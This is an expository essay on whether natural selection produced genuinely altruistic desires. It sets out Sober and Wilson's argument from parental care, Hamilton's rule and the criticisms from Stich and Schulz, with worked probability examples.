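# Evolutionary arguments that natural selection would produce genuinely altruistic desires

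## What does it mean to say that evolution made us care about others?

The evolutionary argument for psychological altruism holds that natural selection probably made humans care about the welfare of others for its own sake, as well as their own. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson set it out in their 1998 book *Unto Others*, using human parents as their test case. They argued that parents who cared only about their own pleasure and pain would look after their children less reliably than parents who also cared about the children themselves, so selection would probably have favoured the caring parents. Philosophers have disputed the argument ever since, and some have proposed other evolutionary arguments for the same conclusion.

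The debate over whether people are ever genuinely altruistic is much older than evolutionary theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* dates it at least to the second book of Plato's *Republic*. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "of all voluntary acts, the object is to every man his own good", and Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill held similar views. Joseph Butler, David Hume and Adam Smith thought that people sometimes act out of real concern for one another. Much moral and political theory depends on who was right. If Hobbes was right, any answer to "why should I be moral?" has to appeal to the self-interest of the person asking, and a state that wants helpful citizens has to give them a selfish reason to help.

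### Two things called altruism

Biologists and philosophers use the word "altruism" for different things, and conflating them causes much confusion. Evolutionary altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the motive. Psychological altruism depends only on motive, and a psychological altruist has at least some desires for the welfare of others for its own sake.

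An organism can be an evolutionary altruist without having a mind. The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as single cells that hunt bacteria. When the cells starve, they gather into a slug, crawl to a new place and build a fruiting body, a tiny stalk with spores at the top. About 20% of the cells die to form the stalk (Medina, Larsen and colleagues, 2024, *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success*). The dead stalk lifts the surviving cells up to a few millimetres above the soil, where a passing insect is more likely to carry them off. Amoebae have no desires, but the stalk cells give up all reproduction, and this benefits the spores.

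In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006), a critique of Sober and Wilson, the philosopher Stephen Stich illustrates the reverse case with a parent. A mother who wants her child to flourish, for the child's own sake, is a psychological altruist. But what she does for the child typically increases the number of her descendants, so her behaviour isn't altruistic in the evolutionary sense.

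So a behaviour's effect on fitness doesn't reveal the motive behind it. Maternal care spread because mothers who gave it left more descendants. That explains why such care exists but leaves open what the mother herself wants. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that Darwin settled the old debate in favour of Hobbes, though popular books on evolution have often left that impression. The biologist Michael Ghiselin expressed a similar view in 1974 when he wrote, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed". Talk of "selfish genes" doesn't change this, since genes have no aims. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* points out, a biologist can tell a selfish-gene story about any trait that evolved by natural selection, including a sincere love of one's children.

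Economists and anthropologists sometimes use "altruism" in another way, for any action that comes from a preference for improving someone else's welfare at some cost to oneself. This definition doesn't address the central question in the philosophical debate, which is whether the person wants the other's welfare for its own sake or for the sake of something else.

### What people want for its own sake

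Philosophers usually explain this difference with a simple account of practical reasoning, in which a desire and a belief together cause a further desire. For example, someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street comes to want to go to Main Street. That desire can combine with another belief to produce another, and so on, until the person wants to do something they can do directly, such as stand up.

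A desire is instrumental if a person has it only because they believe that satisfying it will serve another desire. Someone who wants to go to Main Street only to visit a bar there would lose that desire on learning that the bar had closed. Not every desire can be instrumental, or the chain would run back forever or turn in a circle. Some chains must start with ultimate desires, which are desires for something for its own sake and don't come from this kind of reasoning. An ultimate desire need not be strong or noble, and a passing wish for something sweet can be one.

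Suppose a father wants to take his feverish child to a doctor because he wants the child to get well. He may want the child's recovery for its own sake. Or he may want it because he wants to stop feeling frightened and believes he will stay frightened until the child recovers. Either way, he wants the child to get well and takes the child to the doctor. An observer would see no difference, and quite possibly the father couldn't tell which was true of him either.

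Psychological egoism is the view that all ultimate desires concern oneself. Egoists accept that the father wants his child to recover, but they hold that this desire, like every desire for another person's good, is instrumental. Some egoists allow a long list of self-directed ultimate desires, including survival, wealth, power and prestige. Psychological hedonism is the form of egoism that holds that our only ultimate desires are to have pleasure and avoid pain ourselves. Sober and Wilson took hedonism as their opponent because they thought it was the hardest version of egoism to refute. An egoist whose list contains only wealth and survival has trouble explaining why parents give up wealth, sleep and sometimes their lives for their children, but a hedonist can always suggest that the parents would have felt worse if they hadn't.

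Sober and Wilson defend motivational pluralism, the view that people have both self-directed and other-directed ultimate desires. Pluralists accept that people want pleasure for its own sake and that many kind acts have selfish motives. Their position is easier to defend than egoism, because egoism is a claim about *all* ultimate desires. One ultimate desire for another's welfare, in one person, is enough to make egoism false as a claim about everyone, even if that desire is weak and usually outweighed by other desires. A successful argument against egoism might therefore tell us very little about how much people care, or about how many others they care for.

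Some desires fit neither description. Butler noticed in the eighteenth century that a vengeful person may want an enemy to suffer even when there is nothing to gain from it. That isn't a desire for the enemy's welfare, and it isn't obviously a desire about oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the desire that great works of art survive, the desire to do one's duty and the desire to obey God's commandments. If people want any of these things for its own sake, egoism is false, but psychological altruism might be false too. So an argument for altruism has to show that we have an ultimate desire for somebody else's good, not just one that isn't selfish. The desire that I be the one to relieve my friend's suffering is a borderline case. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz would classify desires partly by the process that produced them. A parent's desire that a child live and be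 healthy is a very clear case of a desire for another's good, provided that it is ultimate.

According to the London Review of Books' review of *Unto Others*, Sober and Wilson turned to natural selection because they thought neither philosophical argument nor the usual psychological experiments could settle whether people have genuinely altruistic desires. A hedonist can answer a thought experiment or a laboratory result by proposing another private reward, such as a warm feeling or relief from guilt, that would have led to the same choice.

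### Motives as mechanisms

To apply natural selection to the case of the father and his feverish child, we have to treat his motive as what biologists call a proximate mechanism, the device inside an organism that produces a behaviour. Many birds, for example, have an innate tendency to care for whatever young they find in their nest. Those young are nearly always their own, so the tendency does roughly what selection favours, which is to direct food to offspring. The bird needs no idea of kinship. Cuckoos exploit the fact that the tendency extends to any young in the nest, and the host bird goes on feeding the cuckoo chick.

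A human motive can play the same part as the bird's tendency, linking circumstances (the child has a fever) to behaviour (the parent drives the child to the doctor). If genes have some influence on which motives people develop, selection can favour one motive over another, just as it can favour one kind of eye over another. The influence need not be strong. When biologists speak of a gene "for" altruism, they mean a gene that makes the behaviour somewhat more likely, which leaves plenty of room for upbringing and culture.

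Selection acts on motives only through their effects. If a father who wanted his child's health for its own sake and a father who wanted only to stop feeling frightened behaved identically in every situation, and if their brains took the same resources to build and run, selection could not favour either of them. An evolutionary argument about motives therefore needs some difference in behaviour or in the resources required. Sober and Wilson look mainly for a difference in reliability, meaning how often a mechanism produces care when a child needs it and withholds care when the child does not.

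### Hamilton's rule

The best-known result on the evolution of helping shows the gap between behaviour and motive clearly. In Darwin's theory, a trait that reduces its bearer's reproduction should disappear, and the death of the amoeba's stalk cells is such a trait. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, gave the explanation most biologists now accept. Relatives share genes, so a gene that causes its bearer to help relatives can spread through the copies they carry.

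Hamilton put this in terms of a quantity that he named inclusive fitness: an organism's own reproductive success plus its effects on its relatives' success, weighted by relatedness. To avoid counting the same help twice, he left out of the organism's own success whatever it owes to the help or harm of its neighbours. The weight, *r*, is the expected share of genes that two individuals have in common through recent ancestors. It is 1/2 between parent and child and between full siblings, 1/4 between half-siblings and 1/8 between first cousins. If helping costs the helper *c* in reproductive success and brings the recipient a benefit *b*, then selection favours helping when

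*rb* > *c*, or equivalently *r* > *c*/*b*.

Suppose an animal gives up its life to save three brothers, and all four had the same amount of future reproduction ahead of them. Counting each animal's future reproduction as 1, *c* is 1, *b* is 3, and *c*/*b* is 1/3. Brothers have a relatedness of 1/2, which is greater than 1/3, so a gene for this behaviour spreads. If the three were first cousins, their relatedness of 1/8 would be too low and the gene would die out. Hamilton summarized that in his model, an individual will give its life to save more than two brothers or more than eight first cousins, but not to save any single person.

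Researchers have tested the rule on wild animals. Long-tailed tits are small birds that often help at the nests of others. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (2014) estimated that helping lowers a bird's chance of surviving to the next year by 23 percentage points, a loss of 0.0287 in the units of the calculation. The helper's average relatedness to the brood was only 0.16, but broods averaged nearly nine chicks, and a helper increased each chick's chance of joining the breeding population by about six percentage points. The study counted only male chicks, and on that basis the gain, weighted by relatedness, is roughly 0.047, well above the loss.

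That sum doesn't include what the helper wants. The helper might be fond of the chicks, find their cries unpleasant, or want nothing at all, and the result would be the same. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) shows this with simulated foraging robots. The robots lived in groups of eight, and their behaviour depended on 33 "genes" that set the connections of a tiny neural network. A robot that brought in food could keep the reward or share it among the other seven. With random genes at the start, the robots shared about half of the food they brought in. Over 500 generations of selection, under 25 combinations of relatedness and cost, sharing became nearly universal wherever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and fell close to zero wherever *r* was smaller. Selection produced this sharing in robots that nobody would say cared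 about each other.

Biologists still argue about how general the rule is. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, notes that nobody can directly observe the expected effects that *b* and *c* stand for, and that in real cooperation the contributions of several individuals often don't simply add up. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, derives a family of more complicated rules for such cases, but reports a consensus that the classical rule works where the effects on fitness are linear and independent. The robots' rewards met both conditions. Whichever rule suits a given species, it will describe when helping spreads, and the question of motive will need another argument.

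### Why parental care is the test case

Sober and Wilson based that argument on parental care rather than on sharing food with strangers or dying in battle for one's tribe. Stich calls this choice wise, though he rejects most of what they go on to say.

Parental care is a useful example because hardly anyone doubts that selection favoured it. Human children need a great deal of help for many years, and a parent who doesn't provide it runs a serious risk of having no grandchildren. It is much less clear whether selection favoured generosity to strangers, or whether such generosity is instead a by-product of something else or a product of culture.

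Focusing on parental care also avoids a long dispute over group selection, in which Sober and Wilson took a side. Darwin suggested that self-sacrifice could evolve because tribes with many self-sacrificing members would defeat other tribes. Most biologists gave up on this idea, known as group selection, in the 1960s because they thought selfish individuals inside such a group would benefit from the sacrifices of others without making any, and would soon outbreed the rest. *Unto Others* defends a newer version. Several theorists reply that the newer version is mathematically equivalent to Hamilton's kin selection in most if not all cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the relation between the two as a source of continuing controversy. The case of parental care doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. Stich defines evolutionary altruism as behavior that lowers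 the actor's inclusive fitness, and Sober and Wilson define it as behavior that lowers the actor's individual fitness, but ordinary care for one's own children typically raises both. Hamilton remarked that the older models, which left no room for altruism, already allowed for parental care, since a parent may leave more adult offspring by giving food and effort to its existing young than by keeping them for itself.

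Desires plausibly drive parental care in humans, though presumably not in wasps, so we can ask what motivates human parents. Parents typically want their children to live and be healthy, which we know without evolutionary theory. It remains uncertain whether this desire is ultimate, meaning that parents want their children's welfare for its own sake, or whether it serves the parents' own pleasure and relief.

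If the argument from parental care succeeds, it shows that egoism is false of parents, and therefore false as a general theory. But it doesn't show that anyone cares for a neighbour's child in the same way, so concern for people who aren't kin would need a separate explanation.

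## How does Sober and Wilson's argument from parental care work?

In chapter 10 of *Unto Others*, Sober and Wilson begin their argument with an organism that has no motives. Oxygen harms a certain marine bacterium, so it has to stay in water that contains very little oxygen. It could use an oxygen detector and swim away from oxygen, or use a depth detector and swim down, since deeper water usually contains less oxygen. Sober and Wilson ask which detector we should expect the bacteria to have if we know only that they avoid oxygen.

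Some real bacteria use something close to the depth method. They grow tiny crystals of magnetic minerals, which align the cell with the Earth's magnetic field like a compass needle. Away from the equator, the field slopes into the ground, so a bacterium that follows it in the right direction swims down towards the mud, where there is little oxygen.

The question about human parents has the same form. Selection favoured parents who helped their children when the children needed it. A parent might respond to the child's need itself, as a bacterium might respond to oxygen. Or a parent might respond only to their own pleasure and pain, which would also work if the parent usually felt good when the child did well and bad when the child did badly. We can't easily tell which kind parents are by watching them, so Sober and Wilson ask which kind selection was more likely to produce. Brunero (2002),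 in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, quotes their description of this as a shift "from behavioral effects to evolutionary causes".

### Availability, reliability and efficiency

Sober and Wilson compare possible mechanisms on three criteria. Availability comes first because selection can only spread a variant that some ancestor already had. A bacterium with a map of its pond would do very well, but selection could not favor such maps if no ancestor had even the beginnings of one.

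Reliability matters a great deal for parents, because a child can die if a parent fails to help even once. Energetic efficiency matters because building and running a mechanism takes resources that the organism could have used for something else.

These criteria can conflict. An excellent oxygen detector might use so much energy that bacteria with a crude depth detector leave more descendants. Sober and Wilson think no such conflict arises for parents. They argue that altruistic and hedonistic motives were about equally available and required about the same energy, so selection would favor the more reliable one.

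### Direct and indirect detectors

Sober and Wilson claim that detecting oxygen is more reliable for the bacterium than detecting depth if three conditions hold. Oxygen and depth must be imperfectly correlated, the bacterium must be able to detect oxygen at least as well as depth, and depth must matter to its survival only because of its connection with oxygen. Philosophers call this last condition "screening off". Oxygen screens off depth from fitness if, once we know how much oxygen surrounds the cell, knowing its depth doesn't help us predict its chances of survival. If deep water also contained more food, this condition would fail, and a depth detector might be better.

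This principle is the direct/indirect asymmetry, and a simplified version of it takes only a little algebra. Suppose that water is either dangerous or safe, and that each detector reads its own quantity correctly with probability *p*, making its mistakes at random. Depth matches oxygen with probability *q*, meaning that deep water is safe, and shallow water dangerous, that often. A bacterium that follows its oxygen detector does the right thing with probability *p*. A bacterium that follows its depth detector does the right thing if the reading is correct and depth matches oxygen, or if the reading is wrong and depth fails to match, so that the two errors cancel out. The probability of that is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Subtracting this from *p* gives the advantage of the oxygen detector:

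(2*p* − 1)(1 − *q*).

The oxygen detector is more reliable whenever the detectors are right more than half the time and the correlation is less than perfect. If *p* and *q* are both 90%, the bacterium with the oxygen detector acts correctly 90% of the time and the one with the depth detector 82% of the time.

The argument depends heavily on the condition that the two detectors are equally good. Suppose the depth detector is right 99% of the time, the oxygen detector is right only 90% of the time, and depth matches oxygen 95% of the time. Then the bacterium that follows depth acts correctly about 94% of the time, so it does better than the one that follows oxygen, even though it tracks oxygen only indirectly.

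A bacterium could also carry both detectors. Sober and Wilson's other principle is that two detectors are more reliable than one, as long as they work at least somewhat independently. Suppose *p* and *q* are again both 90%, and the bacterium flees whenever either detector signals danger. In dangerous water it fails to flee only if both detectors are wrong, which happens about 2% of the time, compared with 10% for the oxygen detector alone. However, it also flees from safe water about 26% of the time instead of 10%. Using both detectors this way is better if oxygen kills and a wasted swim does little harm, but worse if the two mistakes are equally harmful. Real magnetic bacteria seem to have both kinds of detector, a compass and some way of sensing oxygen or related chemistry.

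Parents are in a similar position to the bacterium that oxygen kills, because staying indoors when a child is drowning means losing the child, whereas an unnecessary run to the pond wastes only a few minutes.

### Three rules for a parent

To apply these principles to people, Sober and Wilson treat a desire as an instruction, and a set of desires as a device that takes beliefs as inputs and produces behaviour as output. They then describe three parents by the instructions each one follows.

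The hedonistic parent follows a rule Sober and Wilson call HED, doing only what it believes will bring it the most pleasure and the least pain. The altruistic parent follows ALT, doing only what it believes will help its children most. The pluralistic parent, PLUR, has both ultimate desires, and either can lead to care.

A parent who follows HED may be devoted to their children in practice, but they are an egoist since they help only because of how helping will make them feel. Sober and Wilson defend this classification with the case of a heroin addict who can get heroin only by helping people. The addict may do a great deal of good but is clearly not an altruist, and they think the same is true of anyone who is "hooked" on helping because of the pleasure it brings. Brunero objects that the addict is guided by a belief about what helping will bring, while many people who feel good after helping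 are not. But the parent who follows HED is guided by such a belief, since the rule refers to what the parent believes will bring pleasure.

ALT is a simplification that Sober and Wilson use to isolate the effect of one desire. Taken literally, it describes a parent who would never scratch an itch unless doing so benefited the children, and no real parent is like that. Sober and Wilson think people actually follow PLUR.

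A PLUR parent's two desires can conflict. Sober and Wilson distinguish pluralists who then put themselves first from those who put others first. In *Altruism*, a review of their book, Sesardic (1999) doubts that these are two kinds of people. He says he might play tennis when he could be volunteering at his daughter's school, but would give up the tennis if there were an emergency there. On his view, which desire is stronger depends on the circumstances. If he's right, a PLUR parent can be fairly self-indulgent on ordinary days and still be reliable when the child is in danger, which is when reliability matters most for the number of grandchildren.

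### The child on the ice and the burned finger

Suppose a parent sees that their child has fallen through the ice on a pond, and so believes that the child is in danger. If the parent follows ALT, this belief combines with the desire for the child's welfare, and the parent goes to help. If the parent follows HED, the belief leads to help only if it makes the parent feel terrible, or at least expect to feel terrible, and the parent also believes that saving the child will bring relief.

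An altruistic parent might be just as frightened. The parents differ in whether they would still go out onto the ice without the fear, or without expecting to feel bad. HED needs the feeling in order to act, while for ALT it can be a side effect.

Now suppose that someone burns a finger on a stove. A reflex pulls the hand back before any desire can affect what the person does, but they still have to keep the finger away from heat and let it heal. The pain comes first, and it usually leads the person to believe that the finger is injured. Someone who cared only about the state of their body would have to form that belief before trying to protect the finger. Hedonism is therefore good design in this case, because a desire to avoid pain responds to the first signal of the injury.

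The two sequences look like this:

- Child in danger → belief → feeling → action.
- Finger burned → feeling → belief → action.

HED responds to feelings and ALT responds to beliefs about welfare. The direct/indirect asymmetry favours the rule that responds to whichever comes earlier in the sequence, because that rule has the shorter route to action. Sober and Wilson can therefore accept that people want to avoid pain for its own sake and still deny that this is all they want. The same principle supports a hedonistic desire about one's own finger and an altruistic desire about one's child, and a parent has a use for both desires.

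The argument therefore depends on parents usually learning of a child's need before they feel bad about it. That seems right for a parent who watches a child fall through ice. It's less obviously right for a parent woken at night by a crying baby, because the parent may find the noise unpleasant before forming any belief about what the baby needs. If so, the case for altruism is stronger for some kinds of care than for others.

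"Direct" is also relative here, since neither rule responds to reproductive success itself. Sober and Wilson claim only that a child's welfare is closer to what selection favours than the parent's feelings about it are. The screening-off condition holds only if those feelings affect the number of grandchildren solely through what the parent does for the child. This is probably close to the truth, though severe distress might also harm the parent's health.

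### A worked example

To illustrate the comparison, suppose that a parent notices the child's need 95% of the time and that each later link in the chain works 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The ALT parent has to notice the need and then act on the belief. The probability of both is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The HED parent has to notice the need, feel bad about it and then act on the feeling. The probability of all three is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%. Over a thousand emergencies, the HED parent would fail to help about 85 more times than the ALT parent.

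The PLUR parent has both routes. Once the parent has noticed the need, the altruistic route fails 10% of the time and the hedonistic route fails 19% of the time (because 0.90 × 0.90 is 0.81). If the failures are independent, both routes fail only 1.9% of the time. The parent therefore helps with probability 0.95 × 0.981, or about 93%. Most of the remaining failures occur because the parent never noticed the need, which no desire can correct.

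Next, suppose that the altruistic link is weaker, and that believing one's child is in danger leads to action only 70% of the time unless a feeling helps it along. The ranking changes:

| Rule | Every later link at 90% | ALT's link at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| ALT | 85.5% | 66.5% |
| HED | 77% | 77% |
| PLUR | 93% | 90% |

HED is now more reliable than ALT, although it still has one more link. The ranking switches when the altruistic link's reliability falls below 81%, the combined reliability of the two hedonistic links. So besides counting links, Sober and Wilson need the premise that a belief about the child moves a parent at least as reliably as a bad feeling does, just as the bacterium had to be at least as good at detecting oxygen as at detecting depth. Much of the argument depends on this premise, and evolutionary theory doesn't supply it. One could reasonably doubt it, since pain is very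 good at making animals act.

PLUR still does better than HED in the right-hand column. With these numbers, even an altruistic link that worked one time in ten would raise the rate of helping by nearly two percentage points. The case for PLUR over HED therefore requires much weaker assumptions than the case for ALT over HED. The altruistic route only has to work sometimes when the hedonistic route has failed, and adding it must take few extra resources and do no harm.

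The argument requires the two routes to be independent, however. If every failure to act happened at a final step that both routes shared, for example because the parent froze in an emergency, the PLUR parent would help 85.5% of the time, as often as the ALT parent. If the altruistic route worked only when the parent was also upset, it would fail whenever that feeling failed to arise, which is when the parent would most need a second route.

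### How a hedonistic parent could fail

Sober and Wilson give four reasons to expect a hedonistic parent to be less reliable. One is that the feeling may not follow the belief. A parent numb with exhaustion may know that the baby is hungry and feel nothing about it. Sober and Wilson think it "quite improbable" that parents' pain perfectly matches their beliefs about how their children are doing, and they note that ALT doesn't depend on such a match. The link from belief to feeling is the extra 90% link in the worked example. Stich agrees that it will sometimes fail, but he doubts that this would have mattered much to selection, which relies on similar links in fear and anger.

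The feeling also has to be strong enough. Under HED, the parent does whatever offers the best balance of pleasure over pain, so caring for the child has to beat every alternative. Sober and Wilson's examples of alternatives include eating chocolate ice cream and having one's temples massaged to the sound of murmuring voices. A hedonistic parent who felt only a little sad about a sick child might sensibly choose the massage. Selection would have had to set the strength of parental feelings against everything else that people enjoy or dislike, including pleasures that arose later, and Sober and Wilson say that this may take some "tricky engineering". They conclude that hedonism is less simple than it looks, because its one kind of ultimate desire needs complicated supporting arrangements to produce the right behaviour.

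Sober and Wilson also appeal to redundancy. A parent with two routes to helping will help more often than a parent with one, unless the two routes "hopelessly confound each other". Sober and Wilson observe that organisms often have several mechanisms for controlling the same thing, and that engineers fit machines such as the space shuttle with backup systems for the same reason. Unlike their other points, this one favours PLUR over ALT as much as it favours PLUR over HED, so it supports having both kinds of desire rather than showing that altruistic desires are better. Backups also have drawbacks, which Stich thinks Sober and Wilson need to weigh.

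Sober and Wilson's remaining consideration is that an instrumental desire tends to fade when satisfying it doesn't bring what the person wanted. Suppose a hedonistic parent gets up at three in the morning, walks up and down with a colicky baby for an hour and feels worse afterwards. If this happens night after night, a parent who learns from experience should begin to doubt that caring for the baby is a good way to feel better. The desire to help would then weaken while the baby still needs the parent. They say that the desire would survive only if the parent were "trapped by an unalterable illusion" about the rewards of care.

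An altruistic parent might learn from the same nights that walking up and down doesn't help, and try something else. But those nights give the parent no reason to stop wanting the baby to be well, because that desire never depended on a belief about what the parent would get out of it.

The worked example doesn't include this consideration, since it treats every emergency alike and leaves out learning. A hedonistic parent might begin with reliable links and lose them. Stich thinks this is a much more serious problem for hedonism than the occasional missing feeling, because a parent who stops believing that helping brings relief will provide care only by accident. But he argues that selection could have protected the belief from contrary evidence.

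Sober and Wilson develop this argument for a parent who already feels bad and wants the feeling to stop. A hedonistic parent could instead feel calm and help in order to avoid feeling bad later. They say that the argument "would remain the same" for this parent, but not every part of it does. Someone who acts on a prediction about future guilt doesn't need to feel anything at the time, so the worry that present feelings might fail to arise, or arise in the wrong strength, doesn't apply in the same way. The worry about learning still applies, because the prediction is a belief that experience could refute. A parent who once neglected a child and felt fine afterwards would have some evidence against it.

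### Was altruism available, and was it cheap?

Even if PLUR parents would have been more reliable, selection could have favoured them only if some existed, and their extra reliability might not have outweighed a need for far more resources. Sober and Wilson try to answer both points by observing that a hedonistic parent already has nearly everything an altruistic parent needs.

A hedonist who looks after a child must be able to recognise when the child is in trouble and work out what would help. The hedonist must also be able to want the child to do well, if only as a means to feeling better. To turn this person into an altruist, evolution would have had to make that desire independent of the desire for pleasure. Sesardic describes this as a reorganization of what the egoist already has. This is a much smaller change than the evolution of a new sense organ, so it is plausible that some ancestors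 varied in this way.

The same comparison suggests that altruism need not have required much energy. In Stich's diagrams of the two kinds of parent, the hedonist has all the parts that the altruist has, plus an ultimate desire for pleasure and one or more beliefs that connect helping with feeling better. Sober and Wilson claim only that they see no reason to think altruism would have required more energy. Other philosophers have since defended the stronger thesis that it would have required less.

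Both points are weaker than the argument about reliability. A change that looks small in a diagram of beliefs and desires might be hard to produce in the brain, which might not be organized like the diagram. Sesardic reports that Sober and Wilson accept that the argument is largely speculative for this reason. The argument is very abstract, and little was known about the underlying physiology. He expects later discoveries to force revisions to many judgements about which mechanisms are reliable and which were available to our ancestors.

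### How strong is the conclusion?

Sober and Wilson conclude that natural selection is "unlikely to have given us purely egoistic motives". They argue that if PLUR was available, used no more energy than HED and produced care more reliably, human parents are more likely to have PLUR than HED. They call their case "provisional" and say it provides evidence for psychological altruism. In at least one place they go further, writing that "no version of egoism is plausible for organisms such as ourselves". Their argument supports the cautious wording better, because they compare altruism only with hedonism, the version of egoism they thought strongest, and rely on estimates of reliability that nobody has checked.

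The London Review of Books complained that Sober and Wilson had no precise model of how different motives affect reproductive success. Such a model would have to cover more than emergencies involving children. A person who wants others to do well may also act on that desire with friends, sexual partners and strangers, which lowers the person's reproductive success in some ways and perhaps raises it in others. Parental concern may be one product of a broader mechanism that governs several of these relationships. In that case, selection would have acted on the mechanism's total effect across all of them, and a motive that made someone a slightly better parent could still have been selected against if it made them much too generous to everyone else.

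## Is an altruistic parent more reliable than a pleasure-seeking one?

Sober and Wilson give four arguments that a hedonistic parent would be less reliable than an altruistic one. Stich finds three of them not very plausible. These are that the hedonistic parent's distress might not appear, that it might be too weak, and that two routes to helping are better than one.

The philosopher Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson against Stich's objections in 2011, partly by separating three conclusions their argument might support. We might conclude that people are psychological altruists, only that we now have some evidence that they are, or only that we have learned how to test for altruism, because we can use evolutionary theory to work out which facts about parents would count for or against it. Sober and Wilson mostly claim to have found some evidence. Stich denies that they have, but he doesn't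 argue that parents are hedonists, only that Sober and Wilson's reasoning leaves hedonism open.

### How far weak evidence goes

Evidence can count against hedonism without ruling it out.

Imagine 200 species of intelligent animals. In 100, the parents have altruistic desires, and in the other 100 they are hedonists. Someone who knew nothing else about a species would put the probability that its parents are altruistic at 50%. Now suppose that selection strongly favored dependable care in 60 of the altruistic species and 40 of the hedonistic ones. Someone who learns that a species has this history should raise the probability to 60/(60 + 40), or 60%.

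By Bayes' theorem, we multiply the starting odds by the ratio of 60 to 40, which is 1.5, so even odds become 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A ratio of 1.1 would raise the probability from 50% to only about 52%, and reaching 95% would take a ratio of 19. A convinced egoist who started at 10% would move to about 14% on a ratio of 1.5, and could reasonably say that the argument had changed very little.

Nobody knows the real ratio for any of Sober and Wilson's considerations, and combining them risks counting the same evidence twice. Two independent considerations, each with a ratio of 1.5, would together raise a probability of 50% to 69%. But if both depend on the same weakness in hedonism, the second adds less, and perhaps nothing.

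### When the feeling doesn't come

Sober and Wilson worried that a hedonistic parent might believe that a child needs help and feel nothing. Stich replies that selection has built many important systems in which beliefs trigger feelings. A person who believes there is a tiger on the path becomes afraid, and the fear makes them run. Beliefs often set off anger and disgust too. In all these cases it is logically possible to leave out the feeling. For example, people could have an ultimate desire to take protective action whenever they believe they are in danger. Selection evidently didn't rely on such a desire, even though someone who fails to fear a tiger may die. Stich asks why selection would have avoided relying on feelings for parental care, and he says that Sober and Wilson don't tell us.

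Schulz answers that what evolved can differ from what would have been most adaptive. Perhaps our ancestors had fear long before they had beliefs about danger that could combine with a desire for safety, and selection kept the mechanism that already existed. If so, the existence of fear doesn't show that motivation through feeling is as reliable as a direct desire, and Sober and Wilson's claim about reliability could still be correct.

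This reply defends their premise but makes their conclusion harder to reach. They want to infer which motive evolved by comparing how reliable each would have been, and every case in which selection kept a less reliable mechanism weakens that inference. The precedent of fear is also evidence, and it seems to favour hedonism. If it favoured hedonism by a ratio of 1.5, it would exactly cancel a consideration that favoured altruism by 1.5, and someone who started out 50% confident in altruism would still be at 50%.

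It isn't clear, however, that fear works the way hedonism requires. In Stich's own diagram, a parent who acts to relieve present distress must feel bad, believe that they feel bad, believe that the child's need is the cause, and believe that helping will end the feeling. Someone running from a tiger doesn't seem to form beliefs like these. They want to get away from the tiger, and the fear seems to cause that desire without any belief that running will make the fear stop.

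A parent's distress might work in the same way, by making the parent want the child to be safe for the child's own sake. The psychologist Daniel Batson defends a similar view of empathy, the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that strong empathy for a person causes an altruistic desire to help them. If so, belief leads to feeling, and feeling to action, just as in fear, but the parent is an altruist. The comparison with fear is therefore a good objection to the claim that selection would avoid links between belief and feeling, but it gives much less support to the idea that parents help in order to feel better.

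The extra beliefs in the diagram also give the hedonist more ways to fail. Suppose a father is upset because his daughter has been unusually quiet all day, but he blames his mood on a bad night's sleep. A hedonist would take a nap to feel better instead of checking on her. An altruist who noticed that something was wrong with her would not need to interpret his own mood correctly to try to help.

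The hedonist can avoid all these problems by acting to prevent future bad feelings, which Stich calls Future Pain Hedonism. In the worked example with 90% links, removing the present feeling raises the hedonist's rate of helping from 77% to 85.5%, the same as the altruist's. This assumes that the predicted feelings always come to mind and always outweigh whatever else the parent would enjoy doing.

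The possibility that a parent feels no distress when a child needs help isn't enough to establish altruism. If such feelings failed our ancestors fairly often, it may be weak evidence for altruism, but only against the view that parents help to relieve present distress. Researchers could test that view by comparing parents who know that a child needs them but feel no distress with other parents. If both groups help about equally often, present distress can't be the whole explanation. Parents might still help to avoid feeling guilty later, so researchers would also need cases in which parents expect no bad feelings later.

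### Getting the strength right

Stich agrees that giving a parent's distress the right strength would be hard, but again compares it to fear. For fear to work properly, seeing a tiger must produce much more of it than the thought of stubbing your toe as you run away. Selection produced that difference, so he sees no reason why it couldn't have done the same for parental distress.

The philosopher Edouard Machery raised another problem, which Stich reports in a note. A realistic altruist has many ultimate desires besides helping their children, including desires for food, rest, sex and the company of friends. A parent whose desire to help is too weak sleeps while the child goes hungry, and one whose desire is too strong doesn't eat. Selection therefore had to set the strength of the altruist's desire to help as well.

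Natural selection may even have to adjust more in a pluralist parent than in a hedonist one. A hedonist weighs every option by expected pleasure and pain, so selection has to set only how much a child's trouble hurts the parent. A pluralist feels this pain too but also has a separate desire for the child's welfare, and selection must set the strength of both. If the pain and the desire are both strong, the parent may do too much for the child and too little for themselves.

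Stich adds that this worry about the strength of feelings, like the worry about missing feelings, doesn't apply to a hedonist who acts to avoid future pain. He seems to dismiss the worry about strength too easily. To care for the child instead of having a massage, the parent must expect neglect to feel worse than the massage would feel good. If that expectation comes from experience, real feelings of about the right strength must have produced it. If it is innate, natural selection had to set the strength of the expected feelings directly.

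Only one of Schulz's three conclusions, the one about testing, clearly holds here. We would have evidence for altruism only if we knew that a desire for a child's welfare is easier to set at the right strength than a feeling about that welfare, and at present we have no reason to think it is.

### The price of a backup

Stich accepts that well-designed backups, such as a second desire to help, improve reliability, but he points out that natural selection often doesn't produce them. We have one heart and one liver, and a small stroke can disable a person because no other part of the brain takes over the lost function. He answers Sober and Wilson's example of the space shuttle by citing the loss of the *Columbia*, which shows that engineers also leave crucial systems without backups.

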